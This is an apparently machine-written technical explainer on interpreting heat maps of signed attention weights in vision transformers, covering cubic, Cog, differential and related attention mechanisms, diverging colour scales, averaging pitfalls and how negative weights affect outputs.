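# Reading signed attention weights in vision transformers: diagonal bands, vertical lines and the limits of heat maps

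## Attention weights in a vision transformer, and how they become negative

A vision transformer is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. Its central operation, attention, mixes information between patches. For every pair of patches, the network computes an attention weight, which determines how much one patch's content contributes to the other's representation. The standard design computes these weights with the softmax function, so they are never negative. Several groups have since built transformers whose attention weights can be positive or negative, and such mechanisms are generally called signed attention.

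The weights from one attention computation form a square table, which researchers often plot as a heat map to infer the model's strategy. Saratchandran, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Attention* for a vision transformer that uses a cubic function instead of softmax. They interpreted diagonal bands in one heat map as attention within an image row, and vertical lines in another as attention that depends only on the key position. Whether such interpretations are correct depends on how the weights are computed, which is easiest to see by following a single image through a standard model.

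### From an image to a sequence of tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard vision transformer, or ViT, in three sizes. The smallest, ViT-Base, is called ViT-B/16 when it uses patches of 16×16 pixels.

ViT-B/16 cuts a 224×224-pixel colour image into 14 rows and 14 columns of square patches, 196 in all. Each patch holds 16×16×3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a vector of 768 numbers. The two counts match by coincidence, since ViT-Large maps the same 768 values to 1,024 numbers. The model then adds a second learned vector, the position embedding, which marks the patch's place in the sequence. The result is a token, the vector that represents the patch inside the model. Its values change from layer to layer, but it keeps its place in the sequence.

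The sequence runs in raster order, row by row from the top left. Counting from 0, the patch in row r and column c has index 14r + c. The patch in row 3, column 5 is therefore number 47, the one to its right is 48 and the one below it is 61. Patches 13 and 14 are consecutive in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the image, because 13 ends the top row and 14 starts the next.

The model starts with none of this geometry. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that its position embeddings at initialisation carry no information about where patches lie in two dimensions, so it has to learn all spatial relations from scratch. They also measured how much the embeddings matter with a quick test, fitting a simple classifier on five labelled pictures per class of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ViT-B/16 scored 61.4% without position embeddings and 64.2% with them.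 Embeddings built from separate row and column parts, which give the model the two-dimensional layout, did no better, at 64.0%.

Many vision transformers put an extra token, the class token, at the front of the sequence, before the patch tokens. It starts as a learned vector and collects information from the patches across the layers, and the classifier uses only its final state. Adding it lengthens the sequence to 197 entries and moves the patch in row r and column c to index 14r + c + 1. Other models omit it and average the final patch tokens instead. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the two options work about equally well once each has a suitable learning rate. Saratchandran and colleagues give the sequence length of their ImageNet models as 196, which is the number of patches alone.

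### Queries, keys, values and the heat map

The tokens pass through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention step, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately. The attention step consists of 12 heads that run in parallel, each with its own learned matrices.

Each head computes three vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together set the attention weight between them, and the value is what gets passed on. Write q_i for the query of token i, and k_j and v_j for the key and value of token j. The attention score is the scaled dot product

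s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √64.

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. Dividing the dot product by √64 = 8 keeps the scores in a range where softmax still has usable gradients, so a score of 2 means a dot product of 16. Every transformer, including the standard one, has both positive and negative scores.

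An activation function then turns the scores into attention weights a_ij, and the head's output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values:

o_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j.

The layer joins the 12 outputs for a token into one vector of 12×64 = 768 numbers, multiplies it by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the token.

For one image, one head produces 196×196 = 38,416 weights. A heat map shows them as a grid of colours, with queries as rows and keys as columns. Row 47 shows which patches supply the output at patch 47, and column 47 shows how much weight each query gives to patch 47. The model produces 12×12 = 144 of these maps per image, or about 5.5 million weights.

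Most published attention pictures show only one row of the attention matrix. *DINO-MX* (2025), which describes a framework for training vision transformers, uses the usual method. It takes the class token's row, drops the entry for the class token itself, and arranges the rest in a grid shaped like the image. For a 512×512 image divided into 1,024 patches, this turns one row of a 1,025×1,025 matrix into a 32×32 map that can be laid over the image. The full heat map can't be overlaid in this way, because both of its axes are positions in raster order and each point represents a pair of patches.

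### What softmax guarantees

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im).

An exponential is always positive, so every weight is positive. The division makes each row sum to 1. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes each query as distributing one unit of attention over the sequence. The columns need not sum to 1. If every query puts nearly all its weight on the same key, that key's column sums to nearly 196.

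Saratchandran and colleagues list a third property, sparsity, meaning that most of the weight falls on a few tokens. This one is only a tendency, because equal scores give every token a weight of 1/196, and no softmax weight is exactly zero.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the scores in a row, which affects what a minus sign can mean. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, which cancels. For example, adding 2 to each of the scores (2, 0.5, −2) gives (4, 2.5, 0), and both sets produce identical weights.

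Softmax removes the minus sign from negative scores but keeps the order of the scores. In a model that uses softmax, the sign has no fixed meaning anyway, because adding the same constant to every score in a row can change it without changing the output. This partly weakens a common argument for signed attention. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi, 2026) argues that softmax eliminates the inhibitory effect of negative scores by turning them into positive weights. *DnA* (Campos, Maity and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that strongly negative scores may hold useful contrasts, and that softmax pushes them towards zero.

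### Two activations that keep the sign of the score

The simplest way to let a negative score become a negative weight is an activation that preserves signs. Saratchandran and colleagues use the cube:

a_ij = c · s_ij³.

An even power such as the square would make every weight non-negative again. Models with powers above 3 trained poorly in the experiments because these functions are almost flat around zero, so their gradients vanish there.

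The factor c is either fixed at 1/√N, where N is the sequence length, or starts there and is learned during training. For the 196 tokens of ViT-B/16, 1/√N is 1/14. This scale is meant to limit the attention matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, as softmax does. In a softmax matrix the squares in each row sum to at most 1, so the norm is at most √N, or 14 for ViT-B/16. Saratchandran and colleagues prove that the expected norm of the cubed scores grows no faster than N, so multiplying by 1/√N reduces the bound to order √N. They assume that the entries of the tokens and of the query and key matrices are independent and normally distributed. They concede that this is generally true only at the start of training, so they also try a learned scale. A ViT-B with the learned scale matched the ImageNet accuracy of its softmax counterpart, and the published heat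 maps come from this version.

Cog Attention takes another route. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights*, apply softmax to the absolute values of the scores and put the signs back afterwards:

a_ij = sign(s_ij) · exp(|s_ij|) / Σ_m exp(|s_im|).

Cog Attention was designed mainly for language models, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Its original formula uses the dot product without dividing by √64. In a vision transformer, the sum runs over all tokens. Campos and colleagues trained a ViT-B with Cog Attention in this way, as a baseline for their own method.

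Lv and colleagues kept the exponential because, in their experience, training converges only if the attention pattern is peaked enough. They also tried a cubic function, which would have made the pattern peaked enough without a separate step to restore the signs, but they chose the exponential for its convenient gradients. The absolute values in the denominator keep it from being zero. If the signed terms were added instead, a row with the scores 2 and −2 would have the denominator e² − e² = 0.

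The following table gives the weights for a row with the scores 2, 0.5 and −2. The weights for the cube use the factor 1/14 from ViT-B/16.

| Activation | Score 2 | Score 0.5 | Score −2 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.8055 | 0.1797 | 0.0148 | 1 |
| Cube, divided by 14 | 0.5714 | 0.0089 | −0.5714 | 0.0089 |
| Cog Attention | 0.4498 | 0.1004 | −0.4498 | 0.1004 |

Softmax gives the third token almost no weight, while the cube and Cog Attention give it as much weight as the first token, with the opposite sign. When a token has a strongly negative score, softmax therefore effectively drops it from the sum, whereas the other two subtract its value vector.

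In Cog Attention, the absolute weights in a row always sum to 1 (here 0.4498 + 0.1004 + 0.4498), while the signed sum can be anywhere between −1 and 1. The cube does not normalise the row, so neither sum is fixed and the weights have no upper limit.

Without normalisation, each cubic weight depends only on one query and one key. If the first score rises from 2 to 3, the second weight drops from 0.180 to 0.075 under softmax and from 0.100 to 0.057 under Cog Attention, even though its own score has not changed. Under the cube, the second weight stays at 0.0089 and only the first changes, from 0.57 to 1.93. A cell's brightness in a softmax or Cog heat map therefore depends partly on the other scores in its row, while in a cubic heat map it depends only on the cell's own score.

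The two methods also give different weights to weak scores. Cubic weights shrink smoothly to zero as the score approaches zero. A score of 0.5 is a quarter of a score of 2, but it gets only a sixty-fourth of the weight. Cog weights jump between positive and negative values as the score crosses zero. With the other two scores held at 2 and −2, a middle score just above zero gets a weight of about +0.063, and one just below zero gets about −0.063. In a row with 196 scores all close to zero, every Cog weight would be about 1/196 in absolute value, and a tiny change in a score could reverse its sign. A scatter of positive and negative cells in a Cog heat map may therefore reflect very small differences in score. If the same scatter is visible next to the strong weights in a cubic map, it reflects larger differences.

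### Differential attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) describes a third mechanism, also built for language models, in which no individual score has to be negative. Each head computes two sets of queries and keys, runs softmax on each, and subtracts one map from the other:

a_ij = a¹_ij − λ a²_ij.

Here a¹ and a² are ordinary softmax weights, λ is a learned number, and both maps act on the same values. The stated aim of the subtraction is to cancel noise, meaning the weight that both maps place on irrelevant tokens.

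Suppose that for some query the first map gives three tokens the weights (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the second gives them (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), and λ is 0.5. Subtracting λ times the second map from the first gives 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2. The third weight is negative because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 is larger than 0.1. All six underlying scores could have been positive, since adding the same constant to every score in a row does not change its softmax. The sign of a weight in differential attention therefore depends on how the two maps compare at that token, and cannot be determined from the angle between one query and one key.

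Each softmax row sums to 1, so each row of the difference sums to 1 − λ, which is 0.5 in the example. This is a tighter constraint than the cube or Cog Attention imposes. By default, *Differential Transformer* initializes λ to 0.8 − 0.6·exp(−0.3(l − 1)) in layer l, which gives 0.2 in the first layer and about 0.78 in the twelfth. At the start of training, rows therefore sum to 0.8 in the first layer and about 0.22 in the twelfth. Deeper layers subtract more, so they have more room for negative weights.

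A heat map of the difference also doesn't show that the model rescales each head's output to a standard size after the weighted sum. Doubling all the weights in a head would barely change the rescaled output, so the absolute level of the colours means little when comparing heads.

Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own language model of this type to inspect, since the original weights were not public. They found that a substantial fraction of the context tokens received negative weights, so negative weights are a regular part of how a trained model with differential attention operates, at least for text. For images, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *DiffCLIP*, used differential attention in every attention layer of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. The image encoder in their version is a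 ViT-B/16. They split the queries and keys of each head into two halves to obtain the two maps, and started λ at 0.8 in all layers.

### Newer members of the family

Work on such mechanisms has continued through 2026, and newer designs give the minus sign further meanings. *ZeroS* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes the uniform part of the softmax weights, which is 1/t for a row of t tokens. For the scores 2, 0.5 and −2, this subtracts a third from each softmax weight and leaves 0.472, −0.154 and −0.319, which sum to 0. The second token has a positive score but a negative weight, because its softmax weight was below average. The full method then splits the remainder into two parts, lets the model adjust the strength of each, and applies the signed cosine of the angle between query and key. The weights sum to 0 before this last step, but not necessarily after it. In the first layer, the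 method can also keep the uniform part. It was designed for fast processing of long sequences, not specifically for images.

Campos and colleagues work directly on vision. Each head of their denoising attention (DnA) has two branches with separate queries and values. The first branch applies softmax to its scores. The second applies softmin, which is softmax of the scores with their signs reversed, and multiplies the result by a learned number α that can be positive or negative. The weights in the second branch are negative when α is negative. A ViT-B with this design reached 81.9% on ImageNet, against 81.1% for the softmax baseline, but had 100.7 million parameters rather than 86.6 million. According to the paper, further baselines with a matching parameter count rule out size as the explanation. The separate values complicate heat maps because each token contributes two different vectors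 to the output. No single weight a_ij describes that contribution, so an accurate picture of the head needs two maps.

Some methods described in terms of negative attention produce final weights that are never negative. van der Wal and colleagues also subtract a softmin map from a softmax map, with a learned strength that starts at 1. For the scores 2, 0.5 and −2, the subtraction gives 0.789, 0.105 and −0.894. Their method then replaces any entry below a tiny positive constant with that constant and rescales the row to sum to 1. The final weights, which multiply the values, are 0.882, 0.118 and practically 0. Negative numbers appear only in the intermediate step, so by the definition that matters for a heat map, this is ordinary non-negative attention with a sharper focus.

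## The reported heat maps, and how to draw one with signed weights

Cubic attention multiplies value vectors by weights, some of which are negative, and the two heat maps that Saratchandran and colleagues published show averages of those weights. The maps were a small part of a paper on why softmax works so well.

### Why a cube can stand in for softmax

Saratchandran and colleagues argue that softmax works because it limits the Frobenius norm of the attention matrix, which keeps training stable. In their view, it is not essential that softmax turns each row of scores into a probability distribution, although this is a common explanation for its success.

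The norm of a softmax matrix for 196 tokens is 1 when all the weights are equal, and reaches its limit of 14 only when every query puts all its weight on a single key. Saratchandran and colleagues prove a similar limit of 2√N, for N tokens, on the norm of the Jacobian, which contains the derivatives of the weights with respect to the scores. Softmax therefore can't produce huge weights or derivatives, however large the scores become.

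Unlike softmax, the cube has no maximum norm. The factor 1/√N makes its expected norm grow with the sequence length no faster than the softmax limit, but the two norms can still differ. If the scores were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the norm of the cubes would be about 759. Dividing by √N = 14 would reduce it to about 54, still almost four times the softmax maximum.

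Saratchandran and colleagues tested whether the norms stay comparable in a real network by tracking them while training ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, on a reduced version of ImageNet. In layers 2 and 12, dividing the cube by 14 kept the norms of both the attention matrix and its Jacobian on a similar scale to softmax's. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes a family of such pointwise mechanisms, which apply one function to each score separately and multiply the result by a power of the sequence length.

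The first version of the paper, from October 2024, compared nine activations on ImageNet. ReLU replaces negative scores with zero, ELU and GELU are smoother and can output limited negative values, and tanh maps every score to a value between −1 and 1.

| Activation | ViT-Base accuracy (%) | ViT-Small accuracy (%) | Negative weights possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 79.6 | 80.2 | No |
| Cube, divided by 14 | 79.6 | 80.5 | Yes |
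| Square, divided by 14 | 78.7 | 79.9 | No |
| ELU | 78.2 | 78.5 | Yes |
| GELU | 78.2 | 78.4 | Yes |
| Exponential without row normalisation | 77.9 | 78.0 | No |
| ReLU | 77.3 | 77.5 | No |
| Tanh | 77.1 | 77.3 | Yes |
| Score itself, divided by 14 | 76.9 | 77.8 | Yes |

The cube and softmax have nearly the same accuracy. Their 0.3-point difference on ViT-Small amounts to 150 of the 50,000 validation images, and sampling error alone gives each accuracy an uncertainty of nearly 0.2 points.

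The theory doesn't explain the bottom row of the table. Dividing the raw score by 14 gives the norm the same √N growth, yet this model scores 2.7 points below softmax on ViT-Base and 2.4 below on ViT-Small. Controlling the norm may be necessary, but it isn't enough to match softmax. Negative weights don't explain the ranking either, since mechanisms that allow them appear both near the top of the table and at the bottom.

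Without the scale, Saratchandran and colleagues could not get the cube to train well on object detection or on Long Range Arena, a set of five tasks with long input sequences. With the factor 1/14, the cube scored 44.8 on the standard precision measure for detected boxes, against 44.9 for softmax. The detection model was an XCiT, which computes attention between feature channels instead of patches, so this result supports the activation but has no patch-by-patch heat map. On Long Range Arena, the scaled cube did slightly better than softmax on two tasks and worse on three. The largest gap was on Pathfinder, where a model must decide whether a line connects two points in an image. The cube scored 68.7% on it and softmax scored 72.9%.

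The exact scale matters less. On ImageNet, any factor between about 1/8 and 1/25 performed well with both ViT-Base and ViT-Small. For the same scores, the weights at 1/8 are about three times as large as at 1/25, so the numbers on the colour bar of a cubic heat map partly depend on the chosen scale. A weight of 0.5 does not mean half of a query's attention.

### Two heads, with and without an interpretation

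Both maps come from a trained ViT-Base. One shows head 8 in layer 2 and the other shows head 6 in layer 12. Each is an average over a fixed batch of 128 training images. The paper prints them beside maps for the same layers and head numbers in a softmax model.

The first version used a cubic model with a fixed factor of 1/14. Saratchandran and colleagues noted that its maps contained positive and negative values and looked very different from the softmax maps, but did not say what either head was doing. In the later version, they show the same two heads in a model with a learned factor and interpret them.

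In layer 2, head 8, Saratchandran and colleagues find 14 diagonal bands, one for each row of patches, and conclude that tokens attend to other tokens in the same image row. They also infer that the sign of a weight is not critical to how the head allocates attention. In layer 12, head 6, they take the vertical lines to mean that attention depends only on the position of the key. They add that keys with small indices matter most for classification. In raster order, those are the patches at the top of the image. A heat map can suggest these claims about computation, but confirming them requires measuring the weights and outputs.

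The contrast with softmax is weaker evidence than it looks, because heads within a layer have no natural order. Renumbering them, along with the matching parts of the output matrix, leaves the model unchanged, so head 8 in one trained network has no particular counterpart in another. Showing that the cube leads to different patterns would require comparing all 144 heads in each model, or first matching heads by what they do.

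It is also unclear what the smallest key index, key 0, refers to. In the first version, Saratchandran and colleagues separately took the class token's attention for a photograph of a fish, arranged it in a 14×14 grid and enlarged it to the size of the photograph. This implies that the model had a class token, but the stated sequence length of 196 is only enough for the patches. If the heat maps include a class token at the front, key 0 is that token rather than a patch. A strong line at the left edge would then show that the patches draw on the class token, not on the top of the image.

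### Getting the right numbers onto the right axes

The first step in drawing a signed heat map is to save the final weights, the a_ij that multiply the values, separately for each image. Any averaging comes later, because the individual maps can't be recovered from an average.

The next step is to check whether the weights can be negative, which is not always clear from a method's name. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) introduces a polynomial attention for vision that adds 1 to the scaled score, raises the result to the fourth power and divides by the row total. For the scores 2, 0.5 and −2, this gives 0.930, 0.058 and 0.011. Because the power is even, no weight can be negative, and a score of −4 would get the same weight as a score of 2. A map of these weights therefore needs an ordinary one-sided colour scale.

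The labels should give the layer and head, and whether counting starts at 0 or 1. In a model with 12 layers, "layer 12" must be counted from 1, but "head 8" could be the eighth head or, if heads are counted from 0, the ninth. Ticks at every fourteenth token on both axes make the rows of the image easy to find.

The axes also need labels, because conventions differ. *A Saccade-inspired Approach to Image Classification using Vision Transformer Attention Maps* (2026) describes each row of the matrix as the weights from one token to all others, which is the usual convention, but its schematic diagram puts the class token in the last column and takes the map from that column. In a matrix with queries as rows, that column would show how much each patch draws on the class token, while the class token's row would show how much the class token draws on each patch. Under softmax, a mix-up would be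 detectable because each row sums to 1, but this check doesn't work for a cubic map, whose rows have no fixed sum.

Special tokens are best drawn separately. If the model has a class token, the main panel should show only the 196×196 block for the patches. The class token's row and column can go in narrow strips along the top and left, with their own colour range if their weights are much larger. Some models, such as DeiT, need two strips along each of these edges. DeiT learns partly from another model's predictions and has an extra distillation token for this purpose, so the patch in row r and column c usually has index 14r + c + 2. The ViT-S/16 used by van der Wal and colleagues needs no strips because it averages the patch tokens instead of using a class token.

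Each cell also needs at least one full pixel on the page. A vertical line may be only one cell wide, and shrinking a 196×196 map with smoothing will blend the line into the neighbouring cells.

### A colour scale centred on zero

Signed weights need a diverging colour scale, with a pale colour in the middle and a different dark colour at each end, such as blue for negative and red for positive. The pale midpoint has to fall on zero, which plotting software does not ensure by default.

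The German Climate Computing Centre (DKRZ) *Python* guide to asymmetrical colour bars shows what goes wrong when a colour scale isn't centred on zero. It plots data on a blue–white–red scale from −2 to 10, so white falls at the midpoint, 4, and zero comes out blue. Attention weights between −0.2 and 1 would have the same problem. Most cells in a typical map are close to zero, so the background would turn blue and look like widespread negative attention. A strong positive weight of 0.4 would be white and look like no attention.

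One remedy is to stretch the two halves of the scale separately, so that zero stays white and each end of the data gets its full colour. The DKRZ guide recommends this for asymmetrical data. The documentation for Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, gives an example with a range from −4,000 to 10,000, in which −2,000 and 5,000 are both halfway to full colour. In an attention map from −0.2 to 1, a weight of −0.1 would look as strong as one of +0.5. This is acceptable for locating negative weights but misleading for comparing their size with that of positive ones.

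For signed attention, a symmetric range from −R to R is usually better. Matplotlib's *Colormap Normalization* describes CenteredNorm, which puts a chosen centre, here zero, in the middle of the scale and sets the limits by the largest deviation on either side. Weights of equal size then get equally deep colours, whatever their sign. If half of the scale is almost unused, nearly all the strong weights have the same sign.

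Crameri, Shephard and Heron (2020) warn in *The misuse of colour in science communication* against colour scales with uneven gradients, such as the rainbow, because they distort the data. An uneven gradient can create a visible edge where the weights change smoothly, and a reader could mistake that edge for a band or line. Crameri et al. also advise against combining red and green. According to *Optimizing colormaps with consideration for color vision deficiency*, up to 8% of men and 0.5% of women have trouble distinguishing certain colours. A reader who can't tell the two ends of a diverging scale apart can still see the size of each weight but not its sign.

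A red and blue map of a vision transformer can show attention weights multiplied by their gradients instead of signed attention weights. Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) draw such maps for an ordinary softmax ViT-Base in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*. Each gradient measures how a small change in an attention weight would affect the score for a chosen class, and they combine the products across heads and layers. In these maps, blue marks image regions that count against the class. In a cubic heat map, blue means only that a head multiplies a value vector by a negative number, which may raise or lower the predicted class's score.

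### Setting and stating the range

The simplest choice for R is the largest absolute weight in the map. This scaling preserves the signs and relative sizes of the weights. Cui and colleagues use it and add a colour bar. They caution that the colours show relative values within a single image and can't be used to compare images. If the largest absolute weights in two images are 0.1 and 2, both maps will contain a cell in the darkest colour. Comparing images or heads of the same model requires one R for all panels.

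A single extreme weight can make everything else look pale. Setting R at a high percentile avoids this, and the few larger weights then share the darkest colour. *Vision Transformers Through the Looking Glass* (2026) divides each head's class-token map by that map's 99.5th percentile, then colours each pixel by the head with the strongest result. Because every head has its own divisor, a head with small weights can determine a pixel's colour even when another head's weights are much larger in absolute terms.

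On a full heat map, ending the colour scale at the same percentile can hide variation within a vertical line. Half a percent of 38,416 cells is 192 cells, and one complete vertical line has 196. If one line is much stronger than everything else, the 99.5th percentile of the absolute weights falls among the weakest cells of that line. Nearly the whole line then appears in one solid colour, and a reader can't see whether all queries give that key a similar weight. It is safer to draw the map twice, once with the scale ending at the maximum and once at a percentile, and to state how many cells exceed the percentile limit.

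Some published pictures blank out everything below a threshold, and the higher the threshold, the more focused attention looks. To avoid relying on one cut-off, van der Wal and colleagues measure how much attention falls on the object in a photograph at every threshold from 0% to 99% of the maximum. The same approach would work for a diagonal band. One could compute the share of the total absolute weight that lies in the band and see how it changes with the threshold.

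Cubic attention has a further complication, because the cube shrinks weak scores so sharply that it acts like a strong contrast filter. If the largest score in a map is 2, a cell with a score of 0.5 is indistinguishable from white on most screens. A cubic map with a few crisp lines may therefore come from scores with much less contrast. For a single image the scores are easy to recover from the weights:

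s_ij = ∛(a_ij / c),

where c is the scale, 1/14 or its learned replacement. The weights show what the head adds to its output, and the scores show how the queries and keys relate to each other. The formula does not work on an averaged map, because the average of the cubes is not the cube of the average.

### What averaging hides

The published maps are averages over 128 images, and signed weights can cancel when averaged, unlike softmax weights, which are never negative. If the weight between a query and a key is +0.5 on half of the images and −0.5 on the other half, the mean is 0 and the cell is white, even though the head uses this connection strongly on every image and the mean of the absolute values is 0.5.

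When attention maps are averaged over images, a cubic head's positive and negative weights in the same places may cancel and leave the background white. Softmax weights are never negative, so they can't cancel. If a softmax head attends to different patches in different images, its average map still shows faint positive weights wherever attention sometimes falls. Cancellation alone could account for some of the difference between the cubic and softmax maps in the paper. Maps of single images, or of mean absolute weights, would show how much.

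Averaging also favours patterns that depend on position. If a weight varies around zero from image to image with standard deviation σ, and the images are independent, its mean over n images has standard deviation σ/√n. For 128 images, this is about 9% of σ. Any part of the weight that is the same in every image does not shrink.

For example, suppose a head gives every patch's right-hand neighbour an extra weight of 0.05, while the weights vary with image content by a standard deviation of 0.2. On a single image, the pattern is a quarter of the size of the variation, and a reader would probably miss it. Averaging over 128 images reduces the variation to 0.018, so the pattern is nearly three times the size of the variation and the map would show a clean diagonal line. The line would reflect a real feature of the head, but that feature would account for little of what the head does on any particular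 image.

Averaging maps over many images makes attention that follows content hard to see. If a head connects one ear of a dog to the other, the connection appears in different cells each time the dog is in a different place, so it is faint in the average. Averaged maps therefore help to find positional patterns, but they are a poor way to judge whether a head is mainly positional.

Even a stable average does not prove that position is the cause. Photographs tend to have sky at the top and the main subject near the middle. A head that responds to sky would give the top patches similar weights across many images, and its average would look much like that of a head that responds to position.

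Isolated specks deserve little attention. If the means of all 38,416 cells were normally distributed noise, about 104 would lie more than three standard deviations from zero. A long line of cells with the same sign is harder to explain by chance, although the weights of neighbouring patches are not independent, because the patches often look alike. A simple check is to split the batch into two sets of 64 images and see whether the pattern appears in both.

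### Mean, mean absolute value and sign consistency

Three summary maps preserve most of what a single average loses. Write a_ij(t) for the weight on image t. Over n images, the mean and the mean absolute value are

m_ij = (1/n) Σ_t a_ij(t) and b_ij = (1/n) Σ_t |a_ij(t)|,

and the sign consistency is their ratio, with the sign of the mean removed:

c_ij = |m_ij| / b_ij.

Sign consistency lies between 0 and 1, because the absolute value of a sum can't exceed the sum of the absolute values. It equals 1 if the weight never changes sign, and 0 if the positive and negative contributions cancel exactly. Softmax weights have a sign consistency of 1 everywhere. The table gives the three numbers for some simple cases.

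| Weight across the images | Mean | Mean absolute value | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 on all | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| +0.5 on three quarters, −0.5 on one quarter | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 on half, −0.5 on half | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| +0.9 on a tenth, −0.1 on nine tenths | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| +0.01 on all | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

In the fourth case, the weight is negative on 90% of the images, yet the sign consistency is 0 because large weights count more than small ones. The measure therefore does not give the share of images on which the sign agrees. This matters particularly for cubic attention, where a few images with high scores can dominate the result. To find how often each sign occurs, it is better to count the positive weights directly.

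Sign consistency should never appear alone because, as the last case shows, a negligible weight can have a perfect score. Cells with a very small mean absolute value are best drawn in grey, with the cut-off stated. Where that value is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined.

Chance also produces a consistency slightly above 0. With 128 independent images and weights that are normally distributed around zero, it averages about 0.09. If the scores are normally distributed around zero instead, the consistency of the cubed weights averages about 0.17, because cubing makes extreme values more common. One can estimate this baseline for a real head by reversing all the signs in a randomly chosen half of the images, recomputing the map and repeating this many times. Reversing every sign in an image preserves the relations between neighbouring cells.

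The mean needs a diverging colour scale centred on zero. The mean absolute value and sign consistency are never negative, so they need a sequential scale, which runs from light to dark in one direction. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* draws one signal with a rainbow, a diverging and a sequential scale, and only the sequential scale keeps the fine details visible. The mean and the mean absolute value should share the same upper limit R, so that a cell with equal values in both maps has a similar depth of colour. Sign consistency always runs from 0 to 1.

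Maps for a few single images, chosen at random to avoid favoring the clearest examples, belong beside these summaries. The weights for single images are often much larger than the averages, so their maps usually need a separate, wider color range.

For layer 2, head 8, the three maps could distinguish several cases that look alike in the published average. If the bands are strong in both the mean and the mean absolute value, with a sign consistency near 1, each band keeps the same sign across images and the head probably applies it to most of them. If the mean absolute value is high across the whole map and the bands stand out only in the mean, most of the head's activity lies outside the reported pattern. The average may also miss some bands entirely because their weights are large on every image but change sign between images.

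## What a negative weight does to the output

The effect of a negative weight on the output depends on both the weight and the value vector it multiplies, but a signed heat map shows only the weight.

### Subtracting a token and ignoring it

A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors. A weight of 0 leaves the value vector v_j out of the sum, and a weight of −0.57, shown as a dark blue cell, subtracts 0.57 times v_j from it. A token with this weight affects the output as strongly as one with a weight of +0.57. If its value vector changes, the output changes by 0.57 times as much in both cases, but in opposite directions.

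In this example, the scores are again 2, 0.5 and −2, and the three tokens have the value vectors (3, 1), (3, 0) and (3, −1), which differ only in the second entry.

| Weights | Output |
|---|---|
| Softmax | (3.00, 0.79) |
| Cube, divided by 14 | (0.03, 1.14) |
| Cube, with the negative weight set to 0 | (1.74, 0.57) |

When the cube gives the third token a negative weight, the entry that all three tokens share almost cancels out, and the difference between the first and third tokens is twice as large in the output as it is when the third token has zero weight. More generally, if every value vector contains the same component m, the output contains m multiplied by the sum of the row's weights. A softmax row always sums to 1, so m passes through unchanged, but a cubic row can have a different sum, which can remove, reverse or amplify m.

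A softmax head outputs a weighted average of its value vectors, so with two tokens the output always lies on the line segment between v_1 and v_2 and can never be v_1 − v_2. Weights that sum to zero can produce that difference. Lu and colleagues prove that such weights can reach every deviation from the plain average that softmax weights can, plus others that softmax weights cannot. Zero-sum weights can't output the plain average itself. This seems to matter little, since restoring the average in the first layer made hardly any difference on most of the paper's tasks.

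The proof concerns a single head with given value vectors, but a full softmax network can subtract in other ways. Two heads with opposite value maps can attend to one token each, giving a sum of v_1 − v_2. Each layer also adds its result to its input token, so a head with a suitable value map can subtract the average of the other patches from a patch. Negative weights let one head compute what would otherwise take two. This uses parameters more efficiently but doesn't necessarily give the whole network a new ability.

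### How a negative weight can raise a class score

Consider a head in the last layer, at the token from which the classifier reads. After the head come the output matrix, a normalisation step and the classifier. With the normalisation held fixed, these steps are linear, so for each class there is a vector u for which token j adds

a_ij (u · v_j)

to the class score. Suppose the class is "dog" and the weights are 0.5 in absolute value.

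| Attention weight | Effect of the value vector at weight 1 | Contribution to the "dog" score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +2 | +1 |
| +0.5 | −2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | +2 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −2 | +1 |

In the last row, the patch might show a fish tank and have a value vector that lowers the "dog" score. The head subtracts that vector, which raises the score, so the patch supports the predicted class even though its cell is blue.

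A negative contribution to a class's score can still favor that class, because the classifier compares scores. If a patch lowers "dog" by 0.2 and "wolf" by 1, the lead of "dog" over "wolf" grows by 0.8. In earlier layers, the sign of a contribution is an even less reliable guide to its effect on the prediction, because later layers transform the output nonlinearly. The same change may raise a class's score on one image and lower it on another.

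Some published interpretations skip this step. *FEAST* (2026) presents a model for spatial transcriptomics, the study of gene activity at different places in a tissue. The model subtracts one softmax map from another, and the paper describes the resulting red and blue weights as positive and negative biological relationships. The colours alone can't establish that, because a blue weight between two places in the tissue raises a prediction whenever the value vector it multiplies would lower it under a positive weight.

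### Swapping every colour without changing the model

In cubic attention, the colours of a whole head are also arbitrary in a stricter sense. Each head computes its queries and values from the tokens x with learned matrices and biases:

q_i = W_Q x_i + b_Q and v_j = W_V x_j + b_V.

Now multiply W_Q, b_Q, W_V and b_V by −1 and leave the keys alone. Every query changes sign, and so does every score. Because (−s)³ = −s³, every attention weight changes sign too. The value vectors have also changed sign, so the output is

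Σ_j (−a_ij)(−v_j) = Σ_j a_ij v_j = o_i,

exactly as before. The biases have to change along with the matrices. If b_Q kept its sign, the new query would be −W_Q x_i + b_Q, which differs from −q_i unless the bias is zero.

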